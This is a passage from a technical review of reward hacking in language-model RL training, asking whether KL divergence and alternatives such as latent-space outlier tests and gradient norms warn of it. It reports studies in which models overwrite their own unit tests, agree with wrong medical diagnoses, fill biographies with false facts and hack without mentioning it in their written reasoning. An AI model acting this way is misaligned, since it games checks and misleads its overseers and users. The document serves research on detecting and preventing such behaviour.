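A single reward model can also learn to be cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it with a method they call PET. At each step, they sample responses from the SFT model and find the one that the current reward model scores highest. They then adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy, while still predicting the recorded preferences. The loss they minimise is

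$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{\text{best}})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\right] + w\,L(r)$$

where L(r) is the ordinary loss on the preference data and w is a weight, set to 10. A high score survives only if the preference data support it, since lowering it would then increase L(r).

The PET experiments used Reddit summaries, with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models as policy and reward model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the summaries against human-written ones. Under best-of-n, PET's pessimistic reward model had a win rate 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the ordinary reward model's at every n tested from 16 to 128. Since KL depends only on n, these gains came at equal KL.

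They then trained policies with PPO, with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate without penalty | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty led to a large KL and a collapse in quality, as expected. With the pessimistic reward model, the unpenalised policy moved 114 nats from the reference policy and did better than the penalised policy trained on the same reward. A threshold of, say, 50 nats would have flagged both unpenalised runs, although quality collapsed only in the run with the ordinary reward model.

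However, the large KL came with little improvement on this measure. The best policy at 114 nats was only 0.6 percentage points ahead of the ordinary penalised policy at 9.2 nats. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred its summaries 57% of the time. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, it scored 98.3% against 91.8%, but averaging over two seeds narrowed the gap to 96.1% against 92.0%.

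The two unpenalised runs also ended at different KLs, and Xu and colleagues do not give the ordinary run's win rate when it passed 114 nats, so it may still have been doing well at that point. Their theory does not cover these policies either. It guarantees only that best-of-n with the pessimistic reward does about as well as any other best-of-n policy that the preference data cover. PET trained against the best of 64 responses, a policy at most 3.2 nats from the model that produced them, while PPO went more than 100 nats further. The result shows that a small model can stay good at a large KL, at least according to a language-model judge. It has not yet been repeated with larger models or human judges.

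### Preference data from other models

The usual argument for monitoring KL assumes that the reward model is most accurate near the reference policy. This is reasonable if the reference policy wrote the responses that people compared to train the reward model. Often another model wrote them, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that a KL penalty then does not address the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the responses it scores.

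Let μ be the distribution of responses in the preference data. The distance of the trained policy from those data is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Developers log only the first term on the right. If the reference policy generated the data, the second term is zero and the logged KL is the distance that matters. Otherwise, the second term can be large from the start and can rise or fall during training.

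Suppose the reference policy answers casually 90% of the time and formally 10% of the time, while the preference data are 10% casual and 90% formal. Before training, the logged KL is zero, but the policy is 1.76 nats from the data. If training makes the policy formal 90% of the time, the logged KL rises to 1.76 nats and the distance from the data falls to zero. KL therefore rises as the policy moves towards the style that makes up most of the reward model's training data.

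Eisenstein and colleagues used dialogue data from a 52-billion-parameter model, but their policy was a much smaller PaLM 2 model. They first fine-tuned the policy on the preferred responses, which should have reduced the mismatch without removing it. In their factual-accuracy task, the reward model was trained on pairs of texts labelled for whether the first supports the second, not on summaries. A KL penalty kept the policy close to a model trained on news summaries, but nothing in the reward model's training made it especially reliable on summaries like that model's.

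By contrast, Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues and the MIT researchers sampled their comparisons from the starting policy. Their gold-KL curves therefore come from the case most favourable to KL as a warning signal. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf reward model has less reason to expect such a curve. If the model that generated the preference data is available, the developer can use its probabilities for the policy's responses to estimate directly how far the policy is from the data.

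### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses moves the region where the reward model is accurate. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, k rounds of retraining add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward at a total distance d, and four rounds would move the peak to 16 times its former KL. The gain is proportional to b, so retraining helps most when the policy badly overoptimises the reward model. Retraining does not change a, so errors that act like independent noise lower the gold reward as much as before.

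Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. In their most successful design, they trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the SFT model.

Gold reward at a given KL improved from round to round, but only slightly after the third. The collapse beyond 200 nats described earlier occurred only in the first round. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

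Some of that advantage must come from having up to four times as much data. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which was also trained on 1,000. So both the number of comparisons and the policy that wrote the responses matter.

Restarting from the SFT model also creates a mismatch, because the newest comparisons use responses from a policy that has already moved away from the SFT model. Wolf and colleagues measured how much the distributions of proxy and gold scores differed during training. The difference shrank at first, as the policy came to resemble the one that had written those responses, and grew again at high KL. The two distributions were therefore closest at a KL above zero from the reference policy.

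Gao and colleagues' formula instead describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended. When Wolf and colleagues trained a policy this way, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with reward models trained on fresh comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost entropy, meaning that after so much optimisation the policy's answers varied too little for training to find better ones.

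This does not refute the formula, which assumes that a and b stay the same and that developers divide the distance evenly between rounds. Each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds ran for 6,000 steps, long enough to pass the peak. Starting each round from an average of the previous round's initial and final weights worked better, and gold reward rose steadily, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover. A developer who plans to continue from the current policy has to stop each round before gold reward falls far, because a better reward model in the next round may not restore it.

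## Training runs scored by people, tests and language-model judges

Most of the experiments above used a model to supply the gold reward. A few early studies used human judgments instead, and more recent ones trained policies on tasks where a program can check the answer.

### Human ratings

Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preference against KL in 2020, two years before Gao and colleagues did the same with a synthetic gold reward. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same early version of their reward model but different KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The policies' KL from the supervised model ranged from almost zero to roughly 250 nats.

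As KL increased, labelers preferred the summaries more often at first, then less often. The reward model kept predicting improvement, and its predictions eventually became negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. One heavily optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

This is still some of the most direct evidence that human preference rises and falls as synthetic gold reward does. Every policy used the same reward model, so the result supports using KL to rank runs that share a reward model. But it covers only one reward model and one task, and garbled text like the example is easy to catch without KL.

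Measuring such curves takes many human comparisons. Suppose labelers prefer a policy's summaries about half the time, and a developer wants to detect a drop of 5 percentage points in that rate between two checkpoints. With 800 comparisons at each checkpoint, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is barely small enough to detect the drop. A curve with ten checkpoints would need 8,000 comparisons.

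In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's early assistants, with up to 52 billion parameters, on crowdworkers' comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the reward model's score (the proxy reward) rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, so quadrupling KL roughly doubled the gain.

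Their explanation starts with a small step of size ε away from the reference policy. KL is lowest at the reference policy, so the step raises it in proportion to ε². The reward changes in proportion to ε, and therefore to the square root of KL. This argument covers only the start of training, but this relationship continued well beyond it.

The pattern describes the proxy reward, so it is little evidence about hacking. To test the reward separately, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's were lower. Larger reward models were more robust. This check is still optimistic, because both models learned from the same crowdworkers' judgements.

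Their KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, so it subtracted at most 0.1 from the reward when KL was below 100 nats. They noted that KL usually stayed below that level and that the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

### Length as a source of reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain in RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets covering WebGPT questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and general assistant dialogue. They grouped answers by length and compared the rewards of the SFT model and the trained policy within each group. Any gain that disappears in this comparison comes from writing longer answers.

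Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for at least 70% of the reward gain on two of three datasets. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length. According to a language-model judge, these policies achieved most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over the SFT model. The experiment cannot show whether the longer answers were more useful or the judge shared the reward model's bias toward length.

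A stronger KL penalty was one of the remedies they tried, but the policies still wrote longer answers than the SFT model. The square-root bound helps explain why. If answer lengths are roughly normal under the reference policy, raising the average length by one standard deviation can take as little as 0.5 nats of KL divergence. A penalty strict enough to prevent that would also prevent most useful changes.

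People can be misled in similar ways. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labelers rated these summaries very highly, and the researchers suspected that the labelers were relying on simple heuristics. If so, human ratings would have kept rising with KL while the policy learned to satisfy those heuristics.

### Reasoning recipes with and without a KL penalty

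The usual case for a KL penalty is weaker when a program checks the final answer. *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, describes reinforcement learning using GRPO without the KL term. *Olmo 3* (Olmo Team, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, also omits the term because removing it allows less restricted updates and, the team found, caused neither overoptimisation nor unstable training.

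That finding is reassuring about the rewards the Olmo team used, which were mostly checks on maths, code and instruction-following. It is weaker evidence about other rewards, because a run without a penalty goes wrong only if the reward has errors the policy can exploit.

Other teams kept a KL term. Ackermann and colleagues cite Moonshot AI's Kimi team as having done so for stability, but *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) measures KL from the policy at the start of each iteration, not from the original model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a new reference policy every 400 steps.

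Keeping the penalty can therefore make less difference than it seems. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty coefficient is 0.001, the KL divergence from the reference policy would have to reach 1,000 nats before the penalty cancelled that reward. When the penalty is this weak, a run without hacking is almost no evidence about whether KL penalties prevent it.

### The same maths problems with a rule and a judge

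Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty with two kinds of reward on the same task. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using GRPO. In one version, a rule checked whether the final answer was correct and a second reward encouraged the required format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced the correctness rule. This judge saw the problem, the true answer and the policy's full response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems:

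| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the smaller model did 8 percentage points worse when the penalty was applied. Its results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 1 point or less, so the drop is much larger than the noise. The larger model did only half a point worse, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

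With the judge, the larger model collapsed when the penalty was removed, ending far below its accuracy before training. The smaller model did slightly better with the penalty, but the 3.5-point difference is within the noise, since its unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The evidence that a KL penalty prevents collapse here therefore comes from one pair of runs. The 54-point gap is too large to come from the choice of test questions, but a run with another seed might not have collapsed.

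The policies inflated the judge's scores by adding excess brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. In the unpenalised runs of the smaller model, the judge's score rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early.

The KL penalty also recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training with the judge instead of the rule. When both were penalised, policies trained with the judge were still 17 to 20 points less accurate than those trained with the rule. Replacing the judge with a rule helped far more than adding a KL penalty. Penalising the gradient norm, a third method, beat the KL penalty in all four settings.

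These accuracies compare runs by penalty, not by KL from the reference policy, but they set a minimum on how far the unpenalised policies moved. By the formula for partial changes, raising accuracy from 3.0% to 52.1% takes at least 1.15 nats. Raising it from 37.5% to 72.9% takes at least 0.26 nats, and the collapse from 37.5% to 1.9% takes at least 0.39. The minimum KL for the smaller model's real improvement is therefore about three times the minimum for the larger model's collapse. The penalty hurt the smaller model more, possibly because that model had further to move.

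The KL of the collapsed policy was probably much higher than its minimum, because the reference policy would rarely write strange tags, so a KL plot might well have exposed this hack. But a threshold low enough to catch every possible collapse of this size would also have stopped the smaller model from learning.

Ackermann and colleagues describe a subtler problem that arose even when a rule scored the answers. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a harder set of problems, without regularisation. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy kept rising on the easiest fifth of the questions, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but fell by 1 to 2 points in each of the other fifths. They call this a form of reward hacking. That seems too strong, because the rule rewarded only correct answers and the policy gained nothing from errors in the rule.

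### A model that overwrites its tests

A policy can also exploit flawed tests. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built a coding environment with a deliberate loophole. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had to solve 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. They mentioned in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one.

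Nothing in the prompt suggested doing this, and before training the model tried to cheat in only 0.09% of its responses. It still found the loophole in every run, within about 80 to 100 steps. This is less surprising given that each step used 256 responses, enough to produce about one attempt every four steps even if the rate never rose.

After training, the model hacked in about 79% of responses to new problems, meaning that its code passed its own tests but failed the real ones. In another 14%, it wrote a correct solution but still replaced the tests. The evaluation used different names for the test function than training did, so the model had not just memorised one name. Some policies defined a function that did nothing, and others printed results without checking them.

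In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps in an updated version of the environment, with ten seeds. This time the paper reports the KL penalty coefficient, which was 0.001. All ten runs without a monitor ended up reward hacking, so a penalty of this size did not prevent it.

Neither report gives the KL that the hacked runs reached, but the published hack rates imply a minimum. Going from a rate of 0.09% to 79% takes at least 5.0 nats per response, which averages 0.017 nats per token in a 300-token answer.

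Legitimate progress required much less KL than the hack. By the time hacking rose sharply, the model was solving about 35% of the training problems, up from 20%, and that improvement can take as little as 0.06 nats. KL might have been a useful warning sign in this environment, because the hack was very rare at first and then became nearly universal. But the increase might not have stood out if harmless changes had already produced a lot of KL, and nobody has published the KL curve for these runs.

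The KL penalty was too weak to matter. Passing the tests earned 3 points and the penalty coefficient was 0.001, so under the standard objective it would take a KL divergence of 3,000 nats to cancel that reward. This figure is approximate because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, but the penalty would still be too weak if the figure were off by a factor of ten.

### Why hard problems lead to more hacking

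A successful hack and a correct solution earned the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* proves that the optimal KL-penalised policy then keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy. With a weak penalty, if the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 0.09% of the time, the optimal policy would hack it in about 0.4% of responses and solve it in nearly all the rest. On a problem that the reference policy never solves, almost every response would be a hack.

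In actual training, updates on one problem change the weights used for all the others, so a policy that learns to overwrite tests on problems it cannot solve will probably start doing so on problems it can solve. In some of the original runs, correct answers became less common late in training as outright hacks replaced them.

If that account is right, easier problems should reduce hacking, and they did. With the same KL coefficient, Wong and colleagues tried a training set on which Qwen3-4B initially solved 49% of problems instead of 20%. Hacking occurred in only 60% of the runs and began about 70 steps later on average.

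Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, adapted the original environment to two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. From the first step, both models tried to overwrite the tests in many responses, but they mostly failed because they wrote real assertions that their own code could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, they went back to trying to solve the problems. They then started overwriting the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail.

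Phi-4-mini ended with a hack rate of 99.9%. With the loophole closed, it solved 1.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without access to the tests. The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models.

Wu and Tang then limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Successful hacking began sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama did. The loophole was the same throughout, so the amount of reward available for honest work affected whether and when hacking appeared.

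### Stronger penalties and other loopholes

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) varied the KL penalty directly in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their environment used difficult competitive programming problems and allowed three hacks, including ending the program before the tests ran. The prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them.

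Four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, were each trained at KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to hack at most of these values. A wider sweep on the 32-billion-parameter model included a coefficient of 0.1, and that model learned to hack faster at lower coefficients. The penalty therefore mainly affected how quickly the models learned to hack.

Passing the tests earned 4 points here. By the same rough calculation, the KL penalty would cancel that reward only at 200 nats with a coefficient of 0.02, or at 40 nats with a coefficient of 0.1. The prompt already described the hacks, so using them probably took far less KL than that.

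Training without a KL penalty did not always lead to hacking either. In another experiment with no penalty, the models learned about the hacks from synthetic documents instead of the prompt. The two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. In a follow-up, UK AISI found that models trained with a KL penalty more often hacked without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

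Hacking can also be hard to produce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Yet the smaller Qwen3-4B hacked reliably in the LeetCode environment. One likely reason is that a single trick worked on every LeetCode problem, while EleutherAI's models would have had to learn many. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models that learn to hack one problem do not readily hack others.

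### What a test can label

These environments are useful because a program can label each response. In the LeetCode environment, a second set of tests that the model cannot tamper with shows whether the code works, so identifying a hack doesn't require human judgment. Researchers can therefore measure the hack rate at every training step at almost no cost, whereas human ratings would give them a few noisy measurements.

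EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the score from an exploitable checker and the score from a secure one. Honest code with a bug could also pass the weaker checker, and such cases made up many of the apparent hacks. In the LeetCode environment, the strict definition undercounts hacks because it excludes correct solutions that also replace the tests. When Wong and colleagues removed every strictly defined hack from training, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs, because the model learned to overwrite tests from the remaining responses.

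The labels also cover only the loophole the researchers built. A secure set of tests would not detect code that is needlessly hard to maintain, let alone an answer that flatters the user. For failures like these, researchers have to rely on people or language-model judges.

### Flattery and invented facts

Wong and colleagues built two such environments and used the same model and KL coefficient (0.001) in both. In the first, the model answered patients' medical questions. Each question included the patient's suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. An answer earned 1 point if a language-model judge found it consistent with a physician's answer. A wrong answer earned half a point if it agreed with the patient.

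The model learned to agree with wrong diagnoses more often, although a correct answer always earned a higher reward. The best interventions lowered the rate of agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of models trained without the half-point reward. If agreement had risen by a similar amount from the reference policy, the KL could be as low as 0.10 nats under the square-root bound. That is a fiftieth of the minimum KL for overwriting the tests, because the model already agreed with some wrong diagnoses before training.

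The second environment asked for one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combined the number of factual claims, the share of them that a judge could confirm from Wikipedia, and a general quality score, with the number of claims counted double. After 200 steps, the average scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, had changed as follows:

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
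| Detail | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The policy had learned to fill its biographies with plausible but false dates, places and awards. The judge also rejected true claims missing from its excerpt of the article, which partly explains the low score before training. But the share of confirmed claims still fell by half.

The intended reward, which counts detail only once and includes a small readability penalty, rose from 0.96 to 1.46 during the same training. A developer who used it as the gold reward would have seen steady improvement at every KL. The hack is visible only when correctness is plotted separately, and the researchers had to know in advance that correctness might fall.

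## Other warning signals compared with KL

Several groups have proposed signals that could warn of hacking even when nobody knows in advance which behaviour will get worse, and some present theirs as an improvement on KL. So far, they have mostly shown that a signal differs between runs that hack and runs that don't. That doesn't establish that the signal would have warned a developer in time.

### What a fair test requires

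A fair test of a warning signal requires identifying when hacking began without using the signal itself. The signal should cross its threshold before that point. It should also predict hacking better than a count of training steps does, because almost everything drifts during training.

A test of a warning signal needs clean runs as well as hacked ones, because a signal that goes off in every run doesn't distinguish the two. Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. If a signal has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, a clean run with 100 checkpoints has a 63% chance of at least one. The threshold also has to work on new runs, because anyone can find one that would have worked on a finished run.

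Existing experiments have run only part of this test on KL. In synthetic experiments, the peak in gold reward marks when reward hacking sets in, but KL rises smoothly through that peak, so it can serve as a warning only if the developer already has a threshold. A threshold can transfer between setups, as it did between Gao and colleagues' two policy sizes, but Coste and colleagues' results suggest it can fail between reward models that differ only in random seed. High KL can also be a false alarm, since Xu and colleagues' unpenalised policy was still performing well at 114 nats. None of these experiments measured how often a given KL threshold would raise a false alarm.

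### Dating the onset of hacking

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created training runs in which the onset of hacking can be dated. In rubric-based training, a language-model judge scores each response against a written list of criteria. One of their two judges scored responses normally, and its score served as the gold reward. The other added 0.5 to the training reward whenever it found a chosen shortcut, such as self-praise.

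Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions. Each dataset had four runs, one for each shortcut: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing (labeled "tone" in the paper) and self-praise. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking.

They tracked two smoothed measures, the average gap between proxy and gold reward and the share of high-scoring responses that used the shortcut, and dated the onset to the first step at which both reached their thresholds. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they tried twelve pairs, used the most common result as the date, and reported the earliest and latest as a range. The table also shows an odds ratio and a detector's estimates, both explained below.

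| Dataset and shortcut | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |

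Each shortcut earns a fixed 0.5, so a reward gap of 0.1 means that 20% of responses contain it. Both measures therefore track how common the shortcut is, and neither requires quality to fall. Two of the three hacked HealthBench models still scored above the starting model on HealthBench (44.4 and 43.2, against 42.8), though below a model trained without a shortcut (47.4). Some onset dates are also imprecise. The range for the format run covers 142 steps, so a warning 50 steps before its listed onset would mean little.

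The odds ratio measures how strongly the shortcut was associated with successful responses during the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful response were about half the odds in an unsuccessful one. On each dataset, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, presumably because rewarding successful responses also reinforced the shortcut. The ratio is therefore useful before hacking begins, but only to someone who already knows which shortcut to count. All six runs ended in hacking, so they cannot show whether clean runs also have high ratios.

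The detector is a language-model agent that searches the training log for changes in behaviour. Its estimates differed from the listed onsets by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, though the estimate there still fell within the range. Simpler monitors that judged one step at a time failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. However, the agent compares early responses with late ones and then narrows down when the change occurred, so it dates hacking in hindsight, which is a different task from raising an alarm during training.

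The agent's log contained prompts, responses, scores and criteria but no KL, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent is a better warning signal than KL. Wang and colleagues have released the environment, so anyone could log KL in it and check whether it differs between the six hacked runs and the two clean ones.

### Outliers in the reward model's latent space

KL counts every change in wording, including changes that don't affect quality. One way to avoid this is to measure distance in the reward model's internal representation of a response. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model that compresses each response into a short vector, 128 numbers in the best setting, and computes the reward from that vector alone. Training penalises information in the vector that doesn't help predict people's preferences, which is meant to remove details such as length.

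In this space, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked tended to lie far from the SFT model's responses. The labels cover repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant answers, which are fairly obvious failures. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so the method needs this special kind of reward model, though it can monitor a policy that trains against a different one.

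To turn the pattern into a number, they group the policy's responses into clusters, measure the distance $d_i$ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest SFT response, and weight it by the number of responses in the cluster:

$$\text{cluster separation index} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

If 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 100. If 100 of them instead form a second cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 590. The index doubles if a developer samples twice as many responses, so a threshold on the raw index would not apply to evaluations with a different number of responses.

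When Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It showed similar jumps on sixteen sets of prompts, but these came from evaluating responses to different prompts, not from sixteen separate training runs. They point out that the jump coincides with the appearance of outliers, but this is close to circular because the index measures outliers. The coincidence doesn't show when quality fell.

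Their stopping rule avoids the problem with raw thresholds by ending training when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. This works only for sudden jumps. If the changes grow steadily, as in 1, 2, 3 and so on, each is only twice the average of the earlier ones, and the rule never stops the run. It could also stop a healthy run at the second evaluation if the first change happened to be tiny. The rule reacts to a jump that has already happened, so it detects hacking more than it predicts it, and they acknowledge some delay.

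The InfoRM paper plots gold reward against KL in separate simulated runs. Gold reward fell at high KL with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with InfoRM, which adds to the evidence that how much KL is safe depends on the reward model. The plots don't show whether the paper's overoptimization index would have given an earlier or more reliable warning than KL.

### The Mahalanobis outlier measure

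The follow-up paper replaces clusters with a statistical test. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far a response's vector s lies from the average SFT vector μ, taking into account how much SFT responses vary in each direction:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the SFT vectors. If the vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. Euclidean distance treats the two shifts alike, and in the paper's tests it failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones.

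If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution (unrelated to the chi-squared divergence despite the name). A response counts as an outlier if an SFT response would have less than a 1% chance of lying that far out. The Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP, is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers. A policy that still answered like the SFT model would have a MOP of about 1%, so the measure has the same baseline in every run.

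The test can be very sensitive, though. With 128 dimensions, it flags a response as an outlier when it is only about 15% further out than typical. If training spread the vectors out by 15% in every direction, the test would flag about half of all responses, whether or not they were worse. Miao and colleagues transform the vectors and discard extreme SFT responses before the test, and both steps could change this sensitivity.

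They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and rose sharply later in training. GPT-4's preference for the policies over the SFT models also fell in the later stages. This is better evidence than the 2024 paper had, because it comes from outside the latent space. But they don't report how many steps of warning MOP gave before the preference fell, or how often a fixed MOP threshold would stop a healthy run.

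In the most practical test, stopping a Llama 2 7B run when MOP gave a warning produced a higher win rate than training to the end or training with a KL penalty. The comparison covered eight penalty coefficients, from 0.0001 to 1, so a badly chosen coefficient is unlikely to explain why the penalty did worse. But a penalty changes every update, while MOP is used only to decide when to stop. A fair comparison would stop the same unpenalised run at a KL threshold chosen on an earlier run. Without it, the claim that MOP gives a better warning than KL is untested.

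They also used the distance as a training penalty in place of KL. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 2 policy to one trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty in 57% of comparisons, and preferred the KL-trained policy in 13%. On harmlessness prompts the margin was much smaller, at 30% against 24%. These results support using the distance as a penalty, but doing so makes MOP a weaker alarm in the same run, because a policy rewarded for staying close to the SFT vectors will have a low MOP even if it has found a hack that the vectors don't capture.

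They also offer a theoretical reason to expect hacks far from the SFT vectors. If the reward is a linear function of the vector, its lowest plausible value is the estimated reward minus a constant times the distance D. The subtracted term, like the square-root bound for KL, is an upper limit. It doesn't predict how much the reward is actually overestimated. The proof also assumes that the SFT model wrote the responses in the preference data, but in the experiments the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT conversations and the reward models on Anthropic's comparisons.

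### Gradient norm

The gradient norm is the length of the vector that the optimiser uses to update the policy's weights. Logging it during training adds almost no computation and requires neither a reference policy nor a special reward model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response makes a large difference to its score. For example, an answer with an odd tag that triggers a judging error would score much lower without the tag.

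If the gold reward is smooth, such a peak must involve an error. Suppose two responses are nearly alike, the proxy scores one of them 3 points higher, and their gold rewards differ by at most 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the first response at most 73% of the time, while the proxy predicts 95%. Let P be the chance that two responses from the policy form such a pair, K the gap in proxy reward and G the largest possible gap in gold reward. The proxy's loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

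$$2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-K}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-G}}\right)^2 P$$

If 10% of pairs are like the one in the example, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.01, which is small compared with the total loss of 0.69 for random guessing.

The link between sharp peaks and the gradient norm is weaker, because the gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, however sharp. The norm stays high near a sharp peak only because finite steps and random samples keep moving the policy around it. The argument also assumes continuous actions and a measure of distance between them, neither of which fits text well.

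The experiments give the idea some support. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and estimated sharpness during training by randomly perturbing the weights 32 times and recording the largest drop in reward. They also used the gold reward model to check how well the proxy ranked the policy's current responses. As the gradient norm fell within each stage of training, sharpness fell and the proxy ranked responses more accurately.

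But the norm also spiked after every reference reset, when the policy was learning fastest. These runs ended with more gold reward than runs with a fixed reference, so an alarm that stopped them at the first spike would have done harm. Logged KL has the opposite problem, since it drops to zero at each reset.

In the runs where a small judge scored maths answers, the gradient norm rose as hacking began, so it could help detect hacking but not give advance warning. The plot compares the norm with true accuracy, not with KL. Made-up tags should also raise KL, so it isn't clear that the norm would have been a better detector.

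Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy may also have flat peaks in the wrong places, where the gradient norm would be low even though the policy was hacking. They did not see this in their experiments, but a preference for long answers could plausibly create such a peak, because many different long answers would get the undeserved reward.

Penalising the gradient norm during training, as their method does, makes the norm even harder to use for monitoring, because a low value may only reflect the penalty. The method also failed in a later experiment on a different maths task, where true reward peaked at 0.51 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data.

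### Direction of weight updates

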